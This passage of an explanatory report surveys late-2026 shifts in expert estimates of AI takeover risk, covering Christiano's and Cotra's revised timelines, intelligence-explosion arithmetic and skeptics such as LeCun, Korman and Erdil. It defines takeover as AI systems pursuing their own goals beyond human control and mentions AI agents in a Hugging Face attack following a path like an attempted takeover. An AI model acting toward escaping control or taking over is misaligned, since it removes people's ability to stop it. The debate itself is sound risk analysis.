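| Christiano, on a podcast | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of losing control | The next year |
| Ajeya Cotra | "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence" | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |

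Shlegeris's 20 percent estimate, from a tweet quoted by Wennerberg, includes disruption that people would survive, so it is not an estimate of extinction risk. The change in timing matters most for his 2025 position, because a one-in-five chance of disaster within a year leaves much less time for the gradual learning on which his incremental approach relied. In the quoted passage, he does not call for a ban or any other policy.

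Christiano co-invented a widely used method of training AI with human feedback and later led safety work at the American government's main AI agency. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 but gave his lectures as an individual. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces the full text. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but his estimates also include outcomes in which they survive.

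His view of the risk has changed less than the headlines suggest. Futurism's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quoted him in 2023 as giving a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died. He thought the chance of doom might reach 50/50 shortly after AI became as capable as people. His later coin-flip estimate is close to that, although its conditions are slightly different.

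Christiano came to expect the danger sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". Christiano now gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If superintelligence then had an even chance of leading to a takeover, the risk for that year would be about 17 percent, which fits his remark that going full speed would mean significantly more than 10 percent. Mowshowitz thought the world Christiano described was remarkably close, apart from the timing, to one he might have described in 2016.

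Christiano also asked for more than most moderates had in 2025. He thought developers should probably slow down immediately, because their security was not yet good enough for them to stop safely later. If a company built a dangerous model and then paused, someone could steal it. He wanted better transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and said that stopping development on the current path might become necessary. His position is much closer to what the radicals want, though he did not call for a permanent ban.

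Christiano's language had become blunt too. He told his audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". In 2025 Soares had offered almost the same sentence as an example of courage. Christiano combined Soares's directness with the uncertainty that moderates value, treating any probability as only a subjective opinion.

Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic report or see the redacted evidence. In February, she argued in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) that disagreements about the risk were mostly about timing, especially how soon advanced AI would transform the physical world. By 6 November, she thought Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). That threshold requires progress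 to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause.

A simplified calculation shows how a doubling could lead to superintelligence so soon. Suppose Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in 12 months, and each further two years' worth takes half as long as the last. The next steps take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and together they never exceed 12 months, however many follow. If each step instead takes only 10 percent less time than the one before, the future steps add up to nine years. Cotra's headline result therefore depends heavily on how strongly each gain speeds up the next, which METR could not measure well. Her estimate of timing had changed, but she called the extrapolation naive and asked mostly for information. Mother Jones reports that she wanted far more and better evidence.

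In February, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field had given a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2033. Many already thought the risk was high, but most did not expect to face it within months.

These shifts favor the explanation that better AI brought extinction risk into mainstream debate. Christiano said two things had changed his mind in the previous two months: AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and the findings from Anthropic and METR. He did not credit a book or a protest. But the three people's views are not independent, since they were reacting to much of the same evidence, and Christiano and Cotra are married.

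In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized people who needed METR to convince them, saying they were correcting an earlier failure to believe what the companies had been reporting. An earlier forecast gives his criticism some support. According to his *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modeling, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. But Mowshowitz also thought some people were now overreacting. He put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

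### Who remained unconvinced

OpenAI published research in November that found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI and Anthropic may have progressed at different rates. METR's figure also included unreleased Anthropic models, and the acceleration is harder to see in the public ones. METR's report is therefore not enough to show that the whole industry had doubled its speed.

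Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarized the case against runaway progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, and that each improvement would require far more computing power and money than the last. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that progress had become faster but also more expensive. Smith had begun to doubt that an intelligence explosion was the right thing to debate.

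Other critics thought the attention to extinction was harmful. The computer scientist Yann LeCun told TVW that the biggest danger was centralized control of AI, because it would determine what information people receive. The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman had worried about AI doom as early as 2016 but no longer did. In Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Korman warns that the focus on extinction "is going to get people killed". He expected security failures to give people many chances to learn and to stop dangerous systems. People noticed the Hugging Face attack and responded, which can support his view. Christiano, by contrast, thought the attack had followed nearly the same path as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control.

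At least one prominent skeptic ended up fairly close to the people he had criticized. Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, co-wrote an attack on "unfalsifiable stories of doom" in November 2025. A year later, he debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo a more than 50 percent chance, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. They agreed that either figure was high enough to demand a serious plan, and that governments should stop antagonizing China if they might need a treaty. Patel reports that current AIs mostly seem nice, but the two still disagreed about how well the more capable systems would treat people. Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence for 2027, while Erdil predicted AI that could beat any video game on Steam and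 control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
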